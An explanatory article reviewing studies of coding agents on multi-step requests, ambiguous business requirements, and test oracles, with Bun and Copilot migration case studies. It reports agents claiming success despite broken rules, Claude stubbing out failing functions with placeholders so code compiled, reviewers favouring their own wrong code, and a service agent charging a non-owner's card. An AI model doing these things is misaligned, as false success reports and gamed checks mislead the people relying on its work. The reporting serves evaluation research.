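More chains end complete than stay free of mistakes throughout, because agents sometimes repair earlier damage. In one chain, Claude Fable 5 worked on lkml, a library that writes data out as text. The second request was for output without a certain colon, but the project still contained old tests that expected it, because the updated tests were hidden. At the fourth request, Fable 5 saw the old tests fail and put the colon back, which broke the behaviour required by the second and third requests. The correct behaviour returned after the seventh request, and the final code passed every test. But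 only 27% of the 12,401 tests that failed at some point in the models' first attempts ever passed again.

Cuadron and Gupta also report that agents completed 66% to 84% of the requests in the chains. A request counts as incomplete if any test from an earlier request is still failing, so this figure isn't comparable with the 95%. Agents made a new mistake on only 8.6% of requests.

Some of these mistakes were false rejections, meaning the hidden tests were at fault. One AI model looked for the cause of all 4,787 failed requests, and a second model reran the 1,733 that the first had found suspicious or couldn't explain. The second model attributed 795 failures, or 17% of the 4,787, to the hidden tests. If the same share of the first mistakes in each chain were false rejections, about 46% of chains would be free of mistakes instead of 39%. The models' labels are only a rough guide, because two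 models chose the same cause only 55% of the time in an earlier check.

BOBA-Bench also doesn't closely resemble business software. It covers only Python, and half of the projects had fewer than about 425 lines of code at the start of their first chain. A model sorted the 140 projects by subject and put only two under finance and business. Models wrote the specifications from the developers' tests, and other models checked them, but no person has reviewed them yet. The tests therefore define what each request means, so passing them doesn't show that a user would be satisfied.

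### Does it matter who wrote the code?

A later request might fail because the agent's earlier code is hard to extend or because it contains mistakes. To separate these causes, Cuadron and Gupta had agents retry the early requests in a chain until each one passed its hidden tests. The agents then attempted the next request once from this checked code and once from the developers' own code. Across 11 models, the success rate was on average only one percentage point lower on agent code, and at most 3.6 points lower. The comparison leaves out the hardest projects, because each model failed to produce any usable checked code for 40 to 64 of the 140 projects.

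Unnoticed mistakes did far more damage. Five models failed a request 18 percentage points more often, on average, when they continued from code with one unnoticed mistake than when they had got the previous request right. Only the new request's own tests count, so the old failure isn't counted twice. But part of the increase arises because hard requests tend to follow one another, so the researchers also had three models attempt the same requests starting from the developers' code.

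| Model | Failure rate after a correct request | Failure rate after an unnoticed mistake | Same requests as in the previous column, on the developers' code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.8% | 21.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.3% | 28.5% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6% | 25.0% | 5.6% |

The last two columns give the fairest comparison. The mistake raised the failure rate by 15 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra and 19 for Kimi K3. Fable 5's increase of about 9 points could be due to chance.

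Regressions were the most common kind of first mistake, and 85% of them broke something the agent had built earlier in the same chain. For example, the eighth request for cleo, a library for writing command-line tools, was to add three decorators, which are labels that programmers put above a function, to turn functions into commands. GPT-5.6 Sol made each decorator work on its own. The ninth request was to let programmers combine them. In a new conversation, the agent saw that the decorators had only just appeared in the code and concluded that there was "no earlier decorator contract to preserve". It changed two of them so that they no longer worked alone. The new test passed, but two tests from the eighth request failed, and the agent never fixed the regression.

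A company would normally keep the tests from earlier requests in the project, where the agent can run them. Cuadron and Gupta tried this with checked code. Keeping the tests raised the success rate on the next request by four to five percentage points for the two models with clean results, though some of the gain may come from names in the tests that hint at what the next request needs. Still, raising the success rate per request from 95% to 99% would raise the chance of completing 20 requests in a row correctly from 36% to 82%.

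### Other studies of inherited code

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five coding systems, with two models each, on SWE-Maintain, a benchmark of 100 three-task sequences from 50 Python projects. Agents did each later task twice, starting once from the developers' code and once from their own earlier work. The share of tasks they solved was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own work. If all the earlier tests also had to pass, their success rate fell from 33.6% to 19.6%.

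In two thirds of cases, the agent's own code was failing some earlier tests before the new task began. Agents almost never repaired these failures, and only 1.9% of those cases ended with every test passing. When the agent's code did pass the earlier tests, agents succeeded at the new task 56.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% when they started from the developers' code, a difference that could be due to chance.

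One of the paper's examples shows how a mistake spreads. An agent had to make python_unidiff, a library that reads lists of code changes, accept those changes as plain text. Its code split the text into lines in a way that lost the line endings, and the hidden tests failed. The next task was to accept plain text in another part of the library. The agent found its earlier code, copied the method and failed again. When the same agent started from the developers' code instead of its own, it solved the second task.

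Passing the earlier tests doesn't guarantee that code is safe to build on. In parse_crontab, which reads schedules for automatic jobs, an agent had to make the program work with a newer version of Python. The developers had defined the missing names once for the whole file, but the agent changed only the lines the task used. Both versions passed the tests for this task and the next. However, code the developers added later relied on those names, so on the third task the agent's version crashed in eight of ten tests.

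*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found that agents did worse when working on agent-written code than on human code in 12 of 16 comparisons, even though the agent-written code had passed its tests. The researchers used a method called CodeThread. They emptied the functions involved in an existing benchmark task, had an agent rewrite them, and kept only versions that passed all the tests for the old behaviour. An agent then attempted the original task on both the rewritten code and the human code. The comparisons covered four models and four benchmarks, and the largest drop was 13.1 percentage points.

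The clearest warning sign in the rewritten code was a change in how it checked inputs or handled errors. A model traced about a fifth of the failures on rewritten code to such changes. Suppose the shop's return function receives an order with no delivery date. A human's version might stop with an error, while an agent's version answers that the customer can't return the item. If no test covers this case, both versions pass. A later feature that emails customers about refused returns would then send some of them a wrong answer. Such differences may explain part of the disagreement with BOBA-Bench and SWE-Maintain, because code can pass its tests and still contain mistakes they don't cover. CodeThread also used older models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and ran each comparison once, so some of the smaller differences could be chance.

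In BOBA-Bench and SWE-Maintain, people designed the original program. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had agents build a program from scratch in three to eight stages, extending their own code at each later stage. The specifications describe only what the program should do, so the agent has to choose a design before it knows what will come next. None of the 15 models solved any of the 36 problems from start to finish. GPT-5.5 did best, passing all the tests at 14.8% of the 196 stages. That rises to 28.1% of stages if tests from earlier stages don't count, so failures on those tests explain only part of the low score. Newer models may do better.

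The agents' code also became messier. In 77% of runs, functions with many branches held a growing share of the program's complexity. One of Claude Opus 4.7's functions grew from 38 lines to 240. On average, 44% of the lines in agents' programs were duplicated or needlessly wordy, compared with 19% in 473 human projects. Orlanski and colleagues also found that agents' code deteriorated several times faster per step than human projects did. This difference is hard to interpret because each agent step added a whole feature to a small new program, while a step in a human project could be any single change.

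Tidier code didn't pass more tests. When the researchers told GPT-5.5 to avoid common kinds of clutter, the share of the code's complexity in heavily branched functions fell from 49% to 21%, but the model also passed fewer stages, 9.2% instead of 14.8%. Studies by Pan and colleagues and by Patel and colleagues also found that the complexity of inherited code was a poor predictor of which later tasks would fail. Messy code may still burden the people who have to read it, as METR's maintainers found.

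### Can another AI model find the mistakes?

Agents in BOBA-Bench ran tests before 97% of their submissions. When those tests passed, the request still failed the hidden tests 8.3% of the time, barely less than the overall failure rate of 8.6%.

A company could have a second model review each change. Cuadron and Gupta gave each of ten models 2,180 finished pieces of work to review. Half were wrong, and each wrong one was paired with a correct one that the same model had produced for the same request. The reviewers weren't told which model had written the code, and they could write and run tests before deciding. They were right 53% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

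| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Right code rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.9% | 1.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.9% | 41.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% |

Claude Opus 5.5 was the best of the ten, but its approval multiplies the odds that code is right by only about 1.2, compared with a little over three for the test suite in the earlier example. At these rates, if it reviewed 1,000 requests and 86 contained a new mistake, as in the chains, it would catch about 20 of those mistakes and raise about 70 false alarms.

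The test was hard. All the wrong code came from agents that had treated their work as finished, so it contained few obvious faults. Some of it was wrong only because it broke an earlier feature, which is easy to miss when reviewing the new one. If some of the hidden tests were faulty, a reviewer who accepted code they marked as wrong may have been correct.

Several models were also more lenient when reviewing their own work, even without being told it was theirs. The three GPT reviewers accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong code, but only 37% to 52% of other models' wrong code. They weren't good judges of other models' code either, because they also rejected about half of it when it was correct.

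### What one outside message can do

Cuadron and Gupta then reran the chains with one change. Whenever the hidden tests for a request failed, the agent received a message saying only that verification had failed, and it got one chance to repair the code before the next request. The share of chains complete at the end rose from 51% to 59% on average. The gain ranged from one percentage point for GPT-5.6 Sol to 22 for GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model.

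The repairs also raised the share of chains with a regression by three to nine percentage points, perhaps because the agent began each repair in a new conversation and had to work out again what the code did. But a successful repair seemed to remove the original mistake's harm to later work. In a version of the experiment where the agent kept its conversation, it failed the next request 3% to 12% of the time after a successful repair and 23% to 31% after an unsuccessful one. Some of this difference may be because the mistakes that agents could repair came before easier requests.

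Telling the models which tests failed helped much more than repeating that something was wrong. The table gives the share of failures repaired by the two models with complete results.

| Model | One message without details | Four messages without details | One message naming the failing tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 16.8% | 28.8% | 44.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 12.6% | 14.4% | 37.1% |

Agents also broke working behaviour more often when they knew the names, because they changed more code. They did so in about 12% of repair rounds, compared with 5% to 7% without the names.

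In these experiments, the message came from the hidden tests, so it arrived after every failed request and never after a successful one. A customer or employee who tries the new feature will sometimes be wrong about whether it works. The researchers imitated this with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra by rejecting some correct work at random. When the agent kept its conversation, rejecting one in ten correct requests lowered completion by at most two points, but rejecting half of them removed most of the message's benefit. False alarms did more harm when the agent had to start a new conversation. In the runs that had finished, about 4% to 11% of these false alarms led the agent to break something that worked, compared with less than 2% when it kept the conversation. An AI reviewer like GPT-6 Astra, which rejected more than half of the correct code, would therefore be a poor source for the message.

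## Why are business requirements hard to turn into tests?

In the experiments with agents that worked through a series of requests, the researchers already knew the correct behaviour, because other people had written the software before. A company that wants something new has to work out the correct behaviour first, and it often starts from a sentence like this one:

"Customers who cancel within 30 days get a full refund."

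A programmer who turns that sentence into code has to make at least six choices that it leaves open, even though most managers would call it clear. For each choice, the table gives two readings and a $100 order for which they lead to different refunds. Unless a row implies otherwise, the order arrives on the day the customer places it, and the customer cancels the next day.

| Open choice | One reading | Another reading | Order that tells them apart |
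|---|---|---|---|
| When do the 30 days start? | With the order: $0 | With delivery: $100 | It arrives after 60 days, and the customer cancels 5 days later |
| Which days count? | Calendar days: $0 | Working days: $100 | The customer cancels after 35 days |
| Whose time zone applies? | The customer's: $0 | The shop's: $100 | A customer in Tokyo orders from a New York shop at 8 p.m. on June 1 and cancels at 8 a.m. on July 2, Tokyo time |
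| What if part of the order has shipped? | Refund everything: $100 | Refund the rest: $50 | One of two $50 items has shipped |
| What about promotional credit? | Pay it out in cash: $100 | Don't pay it out: $80 | The customer paid $80 and used $20 of credit |
| What about the delivery fee? | Refund it: $110 | Keep it: $100 | The customer also paid $10 for delivery |

The Tokyo customer cancels after 31 days by the Tokyo calendar but after 30 by the New York one.

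Each of the six choices can be read in two ways, which gives 64 different programs, and a programmer could defend any of them. Whether day 30 counts would be a seventh choice, doubling the number of programs to 128. If an agent has a 90% chance of guessing each of the six choices as the company would, and the guesses are independent, it will get all six right only 53% of the time.

A test can tell two readings apart. Take a test that expects a full refund for the order in the first row. The 32 programs that count from delivery pass it, and the 32 that count from the order date fail. Five more tests, one for each remaining choice, would leave a single program. (The time-zone test needs a later date if the shop counts working days, since 30 working days take about six weeks.)

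But someone has to fill in the expected refund in each test, and doing so answers the question in the first column. Writing a complete set of tests for this rule therefore means making all six decisions. Running the programs can show that they handle the delivery fee differently, but not whether the shop wants to refund it. Only someone with authority over the refund policy can decide that, and in many companies that person doesn't write code. An agent that writes the tests from the sentence alone fills in the refunds itself, setting a policy that nobody at the company has agreed to.

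Asking about a specific order is still a good way to get a decision. A manager who has never thought about time zones can probably say what the Tokyo customer should get.

### Ambiguity, omission, conflict and change

"Within 30 days" is ambiguous because it fits more than one rule. Someone who notices this can offer the manager two readings to choose from. The sentence also omits part-shipped orders, and nothing in its wording prompts a question about them. Someone has to think of that case first, usually from experience of how orders go wrong.

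Two rules can each be clear and still conflict. Suppose the shop promises on its website to refund the full price in cash, including any part paid with promotional credit, while the finance department has a rule never to pay out that credit in cash. A customer who paid $80 and used $20 of credit should get $100 in cash under the first rule and $80 under the second. Each department could write a correct test of its own rule, but no program would pass both. The departments have to agree on what to refund, or someone above them has to decide, because clearer wording won't resolve the conflict.

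Rules also change. If the shop shortens the period to 14 days on July 1, a customer who ordered on June 20 and cancels on July 10 gets a refund under the old rule but not under the new one. The shop has to decide which rule covers orders placed before the change. Some tests that were right under the old rule will now fail on correct code.

*Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (Wang and Liu, 2026) describes a small change to an imaginary company's order system. The system marks an order "cancelled" either when the customer cancels it or when the payment doesn't arrive in time. The company then wants to call the unpaid orders "expired" instead. An agent can quickly make that edit throughout the code, but it can't decide what should happen if a payment arrives after the order has expired, or when the company's analysts should switch to the new status. The old records may not show which orders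 were cancelled by customers and which went unpaid.

Wang and Liu argue that if separate departments are responsible for orders and payments, both have to accept such a change. Nobody has yet tested this theory, but the refund rule would raise the same questions. A program that looks for "cancelled" orders would treat an order cancelled for late payment the same as one cancelled because the customer changed their mind.

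### Agents and business rules

Business software often gives an agent no sign that it has broken a rule. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran, 2026), the researchers set up a fictional company in Odoo, a widely used system for managing sales, stock, purchasing and staff. They gave a coding agent 20 tasks, each with a goal, some constraints and a short rulebook. In one task, two customers need chairs by different dates and within different budgets, and the company must keep a gross margin of at least 25%. The agent wrote its own scripts and ran them in Odoo. A program then checked whether the database matched the result the researchers wanted.

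On a first set of ten easy tasks, the agent reliably scored above 80% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but its performance broke down as the number of constraints grew. When told to order only from American vendors, the agent chose ones whose names contained words such as "American", "Northern" or "Catalyst", even though Odoo has a field for each vendor's country. In another task, it ignored a rule that an employee's days off must be consecutive. It almost always reported success anyway. Ivanov and colleagues point out that a wrong field name produces an error message, while an order from the wrong country usually doesn't.

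The agent had the rules in writing, so unclear requirements don't explain these failures. But a misreading of an unclear rule would be just as hard to notice, because the script would still run. Both models in the study, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are old, and the agent had almost no documentation for Odoo, so current agents may make fewer such mistakes.

Other rules aren't written down. *AgenTest* (Quan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for them in a simulated airline, shop and phone company, where AI customer-service agents change bookings, orders and accounts. A language model processes the agent's instructions and tool descriptions, and adds rules that such a business would probably have. It then splits each rule into cases that state a situation, a request and the required response. For example, the airline's rule that customers can cancel on any of four grounds becomes six cases,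 one for each ground and two in which the agent must refuse.

The system produced 551 cases, and the researchers judged 88% of them correct. Of the 222 cases that came from the model's general knowledge of business, 80.6% were correct. Some of the errors were invented rules, such as one against post-office-box addresses. A test based on an invented rule would reject correct code.

When Quan and colleagues ran these cases, service agents built on one model broke the rules in 89 of them, and agents built on another did so in 121. In 45 of the 89 cases and 44 of the 121, the rule appeared nowhere in the agent's instructions or tools. In the paper's main example, a customer asks to add a bag to someone else's booking, and the agent adds it and charges the other person's card. Nobody had written down that only the owner may change a booking, presumably because nobody thought they needed to. About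 60% of the conversations with a violation ended with records that looked acceptable, so a test that only compares the database at the end would have missed them.

These were service agents rather than coding agents, and the researchers decided which rules were correct because there was no real company to ask. The result still suggests that a model can propose many of the rules that nearly any business would have, such as paying a refund only to the person who bought the item. The company would still have to supply the rules a model can't infer, such as whether it refunds delivery fees.

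Sometimes a company has made the decision, but the only evidence of it is in a record where people wouldn't think to look. In *Era by Eon*, Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026) generated records for a fictional financial-technology company with 250 customers, 3,000 support tickets and 3,506 recorded calls. They asked AI agents eight questions that each depend on a fact no document states.

One question was what discount the company owes a customer, Dovewood Analytics, for poor service. The contract record shows 0%. But on a recorded call, a salesperson promised five percentage points for every month in which the customer opened an urgent support ticket, up to 15 points. Dovewood opened urgent tickets in four different months, so the right answer is the maximum, 15%.

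The researchers tested six models, each in two agent programs, with three attempts per question. The best agent, running Claude Fable 5.1, got 18 of its 24 attempts right. GPT-6 Astra got at most 13 right, and the other four models at most 6. The models could do the calculations, since the four strongest had answered 22 to 25 of 27 questions correctly when the question or a document stated every rule. The hidden facts were hardest to find when agents had to choose between similar records, such as several renewal offers, only one of which the customer had signed. On two such questions, the agents were right once in 72 attempts. The strongest agents searched less on these two questions than on the other six, and they never reported that they couldn't answer.

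Era by Eon tests question answering, not coding, and it covers only one generated company, in which the researchers planted some of the clues. But a coding agent automating Dovewood's discount would face the same records. If it took the rate from the contract, its program would give Dovewood no discount, and a test whose expected value came from the same contract would pass.

### Do models notice what is missing?

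An agent that doesn't notice a gap in the requirements can't ask about it, and may fill it differently each time. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Clarity Is Not Assumed* using Orchid, a benchmark of 1,304 short programming tasks. They rewrote each task description in four ways, using a word, the grammar, a phrase or a missing detail to make it ambiguous. For example, removing the duplicates from the list 1, 2, 2, 3 could mean keeping one 2 or removing both.

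Each model wrote five programs from the same description, and the researchers counted how many pairs of programs gave different test results. On the HumanEval tasks, GPT-4's programs differed in 14% of pairs with the clear descriptions and 28% with the unclear ones. A company could use such disagreement as a warning that a description is unclear, although some of it comes from ordinary mistakes. Agreement is less informative, because all five programs may be based on the same misreading.

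The unclear descriptions lowered the share of programs that passed the tests by 7.2 percentage points on average. Much of that drop comes from GPT-4, which lost nearly 30 points on two of the three sets of tasks for every kind of ambiguity. Without GPT-4, the average drop is about four points. The tests also accept only the original reading of each description, so a program that follows another defensible reading counts as wrong.

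Yang and colleagues also asked the models whether each description was ambiguous. When a model said yes, it was right about half the time. A model could do equally well by calling every description ambiguous, because each ambiguous description had a clear counterpart. Claude 3.5 nearly did this. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, and newer ones may be better judges.

In *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), models had to decide whether to ask about missing details. The researchers deleted one to three details from each of 419 programming-contest problems. In one illustration, a program has to output "the square of A + B", which could mean (A + B)² or A² + B. At each turn, the model could ask one question or write the code. It got an answer only if the question matched a missing detail.

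The problems were missing an average of 1.65 details, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked only 0.29 questions per problem. When a problem was missing two details, the best model asked about both 8% of the time. The models were better at asking about units or rounding than about how to break ties or the order in which things happen. Business rules often need both kinds of detail.

Even when the models could ask questions, they passed 7.8 to 19.8 percentage points fewer problems than with the full descriptions. GPT-5 passed 41.1% instead of 52.5%. When the researchers supplied the right questions and answers, the pass rates came close to those with the full descriptions, so the models could mostly use the answers but often failed to ask for them. The study tested the models without the tools that a coding agent has.

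Newer models still miss most of the gaps. On the same problems, GPT-5.5 asked 15% of the important questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 32% (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026). The paper, *CONTRA*, also describes a way to find more of these questions. A model lists possible questions, each with two plausible answers. For each question, it then writes three programs per answer and runs all six on the same inputs. It keeps the question only if the two groups of programs give different results.

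For the refund rule, this method would keep the question about order or delivery dates, because the answer would change the refund for some orders. It would drop a question about how to name a variable. The method raised the share of important questions that the models asked to 37% for GPT-5.5 and 44% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. About half of GPT-5.5's questions were still unnecessary. The method also can't help with a case that the model doesn't identify, such as an order that has only partly shipped.

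How often an agent asks the user questions may also depend on the software around the model. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), a study of vague instructions for operating computer systems, found that one small model asked three times as often in OpenAI's Codex program as in OpenCode. The researchers suspect this is because Codex has a tool made for asking the user questions.

### What the answers are worth

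Answers to an agent's questions can make a large difference. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 100 tasks from real jobs that had each paid at least $4,000 on Upwork, a freelance marketplace. The agent starts with an incomplete request and can ask a simulated client any number of questions. It must then build the software without further help, and it succeeds only if the software passes every acceptance test.

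| Model | Without asking | After asking | With complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

The best of the nine models, GPT-6 Astra, completed 67% of the tasks after asking.

Part of the gain has little to do with business rules. The agent can hardly pass the tests without also learning how they will start its program and what form the output should take. The simulated client was also unusually helpful, because it had complete requirements to answer from and a second model checked its replies. A real client may not have decided what they want yet, or may have to ask the finance department.

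Even after the client had fully explained requirements, the agents later described 3% to 6% of them incorrectly. Some failures also came from the coding itself, since agents given complete requirements still failed to solve at least a quarter of the tasks.

Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between knowing the requirements and meeting them in *ICAE-Bench*. They wrote detailed specifications for 480 open-source projects in 12 programming languages, then cut each one down to a short, vague request. An agent had to rebuild the project from the request and could ask a simulated user up to 16 questions. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, passed 38.2% of the individual tests, and no model passed every test on more than 13 projects. GPT-5.5 uncovered 74% of the hidden requirements, compared with 70% for Claude Opus 4.8, but passed slightly fewer tests.

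Allowing more questions didn't always help either. On 50 of the smaller projects, the researchers raised GLM-5.1's limit from 16 questions to 24. The model uncovered more requirements, but its pass rate fell from 37.4% to 34.4%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Ready-made tests helped much more. When Peng and colleagues gave GLM-5.1 a set of example cases that it could run, its pass rate rose from 37.4% to 61.8%, even though the agent could have learned the content of these cases by asking and it uncovered slightly fewer hidden requirements than before. Its results also improved on tests that weren't among the examples. This result comes from one model on 50 small projects, but it is good evidence for automated tests. Once someone has decided what the right answers are, an agent seems to use them far better when they are given as tests than when they are explained in conversation.

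### People, prototypes and old code

People misread requirements too. Professional developers found many of SWE-bench's task descriptions vague, and a freelancer who receives the refund sentence has to choose among the same 64 programs as an agent. Gruenbaum and colleagues didn't measure how well people answer the eight questions, and Li and colleagues compared only AI models, so neither study can show that agents understand a business less well than its staff do.

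That is a fair reply to anyone who wants people to keep doing the programming because agents misunderstand what the company wants, but it doesn't make tests better at catching misunderstandings. An employee also has some advantages over an agent that sees only the request. After a few weeks in the job, they may know which records the company relies on, and they can ask a colleague about delivery fees. Gruenbaum and colleagues suggest giving agents a written store of such facts, but they haven't yet tested the idea.

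Another reply is that a company needn't settle every requirement in advance, because an agent can build a working version cheaply and people often recognise what they want once they see it. In the conversations between clients and freelancers behind SWE-Clar, an average of about 69% of the requirements missing from the original request came up in the first quarter of the conversation, and the rest emerged later.

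A prototype works well for choices that show up in ordinary use. A manager who tries out the refund page will soon notice if the shop keeps the delivery fee, but is unlikely to try an order from Tokyo on the last day, or one where half the items have shipped. The company also has to check the prototype before building on it, because unnoticed mistakes did a lot of damage to later requests in BOBA-Bench. And it shouldn't work out its refund policy by trial and error with real customers, because it can't easily take back money it has paid out.

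Much of what a request leaves out is already in the company's code. If the shop refunds online orders from the delivery date, an agent can find that rule in the existing program and apply it to telephone orders. Alves, Politowski and Montandon (2026) found in *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* that this works best for simple features. They had Claude Code move 12 features of a business system for shopping malls from an obsolete programming language to a modern one, in a single pass with no human feedback. One of the three, the engineer who maintains the system, had listed the rules and database operations in the old code and then checked how many were in the new code.

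| Complexity | Features | Match with the old system |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 6 | 92% |
| Medium | 4 | 81% |
| High | 2 | 47% |

One of the two most complex features calculates water and energy consumption, and the other handles purchase requests that need several levels of approval. These two also contained the most rules. The 47% is a rough figure because there were only two such features and one attempt at each. A person who reviewed the result could also have sent it back for correction.

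Existing code also shows only what the company's software does, which may not be what the company wants. *From Code to Requirements* (2026) describes a system of agents that recover business rules from old programs. The agents have to consult at least two independent sources, such as the code and the documentation, before they accept a finding, and they may not resolve a conflict between sources without reporting it. If the shop's code counted the 30 days from the order and its help page counted them from delivery, such a system should report the disagreement, and someone at the shop would have to choose.

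## Where is there already a good enough oracle?

Some projects don't need new decisions about business rules. A company may want its payroll program in a language that more programmers know, or its records in a cheaper database, with every result unchanged. The old program then supplies the expected output for any input. Other work has to follow rules that everyone already accepts, for example that the books must balance or that the program mustn't crash. In both cases, a computer can check an agent's code every time the agent changes it.

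### Running the old and new programs side by side

Differential testing means running two programs on the same inputs and comparing their outputs. Imagine a company that moves its payroll system from COBOL, a language from around 1960, to Python. It pays 2,000 employees every two weeks, so last year's records contain 52,000 payslips. The test itself is short:

```
for record in last_year_records:
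    old_pay = old_payroll(record)
    new_pay = new_payroll(record)
    if old_pay != new_pay:
        report(record, old_pay, new_pay)
```

One employee worked 37.25 hours at $18.50 an hour, which comes to $689.125. The old program rounds the half cent up and pays $689.13. Python's built-in rounding function rounds a half to the nearest even digit, so the new program pays $689.12. Few people would think to test for this, but comparing the two programs' results reveals the difference without anyone working out the right pay in advance. The agent then corrects the rounding and runs all 52,000 payslips again.

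The comparison covers only the inputs that someone tries. A company that pays every second Friday has a year with 27 paydays instead of 26 about once every 11 years, so last year's records probably don't include one. The tester can make up records for such a year, because the old program will process those too. The company also has to run both programs with payments switched off, or it will pay everyone twice.

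The old program's mistakes become part of the specification. If it underpays night workers and the agent copies the mistake, the two programs' outputs match and nobody notices. If the agent gets the night rate right, the comparison reports an error, and an agent told to remove every difference will bring the underpayment back. Someone who knows the pay rules should therefore review the differences before the agent removes them.

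Willison (2026) quotes an account of this method by Andreas Kling, a developer of the web browser Ladybird. Kling used two coding agents to move part of the browser's JavaScript engine, which runs the programs in web pages, from C++ to Rust. He required both versions to produce byte-for-byte identical output. The agents wrote about 25,000 lines of Rust in two weeks, which would have taken Kling several months by hand, and he reported no regressions. The part he chose was fairly self-contained and had extensive tests, and he steered the agents with hundreds of short prompts.

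### Rules that need no old program

In bookkeeping, every transaction appears as a debit in one account and a credit in another, and the two sides must add up to the same amount. A new accounting program has to follow this rule even if it replaces no older program. To check this with property-based testing, the programmer writes down the rule and describes what an invoice can look like. A tool then generates thousands of invoices, runs the program on each one and checks that debits equal credits.

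Suppose an agent's code splits each invoice equally between departments and rounds every share to the nearest cent. The tool tries an invoice for $8,417.53 and seven departments. Each share is $1,202.50, so the debits add up to $8,417.50 and three cents are missing. Many of these tools then search for a simpler failing input, which makes debugging easier. Here they might find one cent split between two departments, where each half cent rounds up and the debits add up to two cents.

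Checking that debits equal credits catches only faults that upset the balance. It misses the error if the program charges office chairs to the travel budget or doubles every amount.

Metamorphic testing checks how the outputs of several runs relate to each other, like the earlier check that doubling an order doubles the amount due. For example, a shop's policy may be that merging two orders should not raise their total price. The shop gives 10% off orders of ten or more items, but an agent's code gives the discount only for exactly ten. The tester prices two orders of $10 items separately, then merges them and checks that the total is no higher.

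| Order | Right version | Faulty version |
|---|---|---|
| 10 items | $90 | $90 |
| 5 items | $50 | $50 |
| Both merged, 15 items | $135 | $150 |

The faulty version charges $150 for the merged order and $140 for the two separate orders, so it breaks the rule. The tester doesn't need to know that the right price is $135, and a tool can repeat the check on thousands of random pairs of orders.

The company still has to confirm that the rule is its policy. If the shop also takes $10 off every order above $50, two $60 orders cost $100 if placed separately and $110 if combined, so the test would reject code that applies the discount correctly. But a manager can decide this without reading any code, and one answer covers every pair of orders.

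### Bun's move from Zig to Rust

In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from Zig to Rust. Users download Bun more than 22 million times a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) explains that the old version had 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves, and that memory mistakes kept causing crashes. Rust prevents many of these mistakes. The translation took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so it has an interest in the project's success.

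The main oracle was Bun's existing test suite. Its developers had written the tests in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on both versions. On Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests with almost 1.4 million individual checks. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy translated a file, two others reviewed its translation for mistakes, and another made the corrections. The reviewers saw only the change and were told to assume it was wrong.

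An existing program and a large test suite didn't keep the agents from taking shortcuts. When Sumner asked for code that compiles, Claude replaced some of the faulty functions with empty placeholders. It stopped doing this after Sumner changed the instructions. Some agents in *Building to the Test* also left the library incomplete, even though they had a working program to copy. Sumner merged the new version only after every test passed on six platforms, and he checked that the tests were really running.

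Sumner didn't delete or skip any of the old tests. On the website Hacker News, where he posts as Jarred, he added that the merge included five new, temporarily disabled tests for known bugs that the old tests hadn't covered. He did have to change some old tests because correct code failed them. One passed only if Bun gave an error when reading a settings file with 25,000 levels of nesting. The Rust version needs less memory per level and read the file without an error, so it failed the test. Sumner raised the nesting to 200,000 levels.

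By July 8, Bun knew of 19 regressions, all of which it had fixed. The table shows four of them.

| What users saw | Cause |
|---|---|
| Some web pages stopped updating while a programmer edited them | Rust leaves certain checks out of released programs, and one of those checks contained a step that Bun needed |
| Bun crashed on some text with an odd number of bytes | The old code ignored the last byte, but the new code treated it as an error |
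| Large projects ran into a limit on file names | Claude had left in a placeholder value, which lowered the limit from 8.4 million names to 270,272 |
| The package name "oxfmt" appeared as "oxfmtr" | The new code looked for formatting marks in the data as well as in the template |

Most of the 19 faults came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently, which a reviewer comparing the two files could easily miss. The first fault in the table didn't occur in the version that developers use for debugging. Running the old and new versions side by side on a large collection of real projects might have caught some of these faults before users did.

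Nineteen regressions is about one per 28,000 lines of the old program, which is few for a change of this size. The count is a minimum because, when Sumner published it, the Rust version was available only as a preview and inside a few products, including Anthropic's Claude Code since June. The Rust version also fixed 128 bugs that were still in the last Zig version. A rule that nothing may change would have counted many of those fixes as errors.

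### GitHub's Copilot runtime

GitHub used AI agents to rewrite its Copilot runtime piece by piece, from TypeScript into Rust. The runtime manages an agent's sessions, tools and calls to models, and several products depend on it, including the code editor VS Code. The agents produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about 14.5 weeks, according to *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026). One engineer, Stephen Toub, led the work while teammates reviewed it and connected the new runtime to other software. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) estimates that a whole team would once have needed a year or two for the same work.

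The oracle was again an existing set of end-to-end tests, which exercise the whole program instead of one function. Downie (2026) reports in *Making the migration affordable* that these tests ran against the new code throughout the project. The new code arrived in 128 pull requests, and InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) mentions an interface that let the old and new code work together in the meantime.

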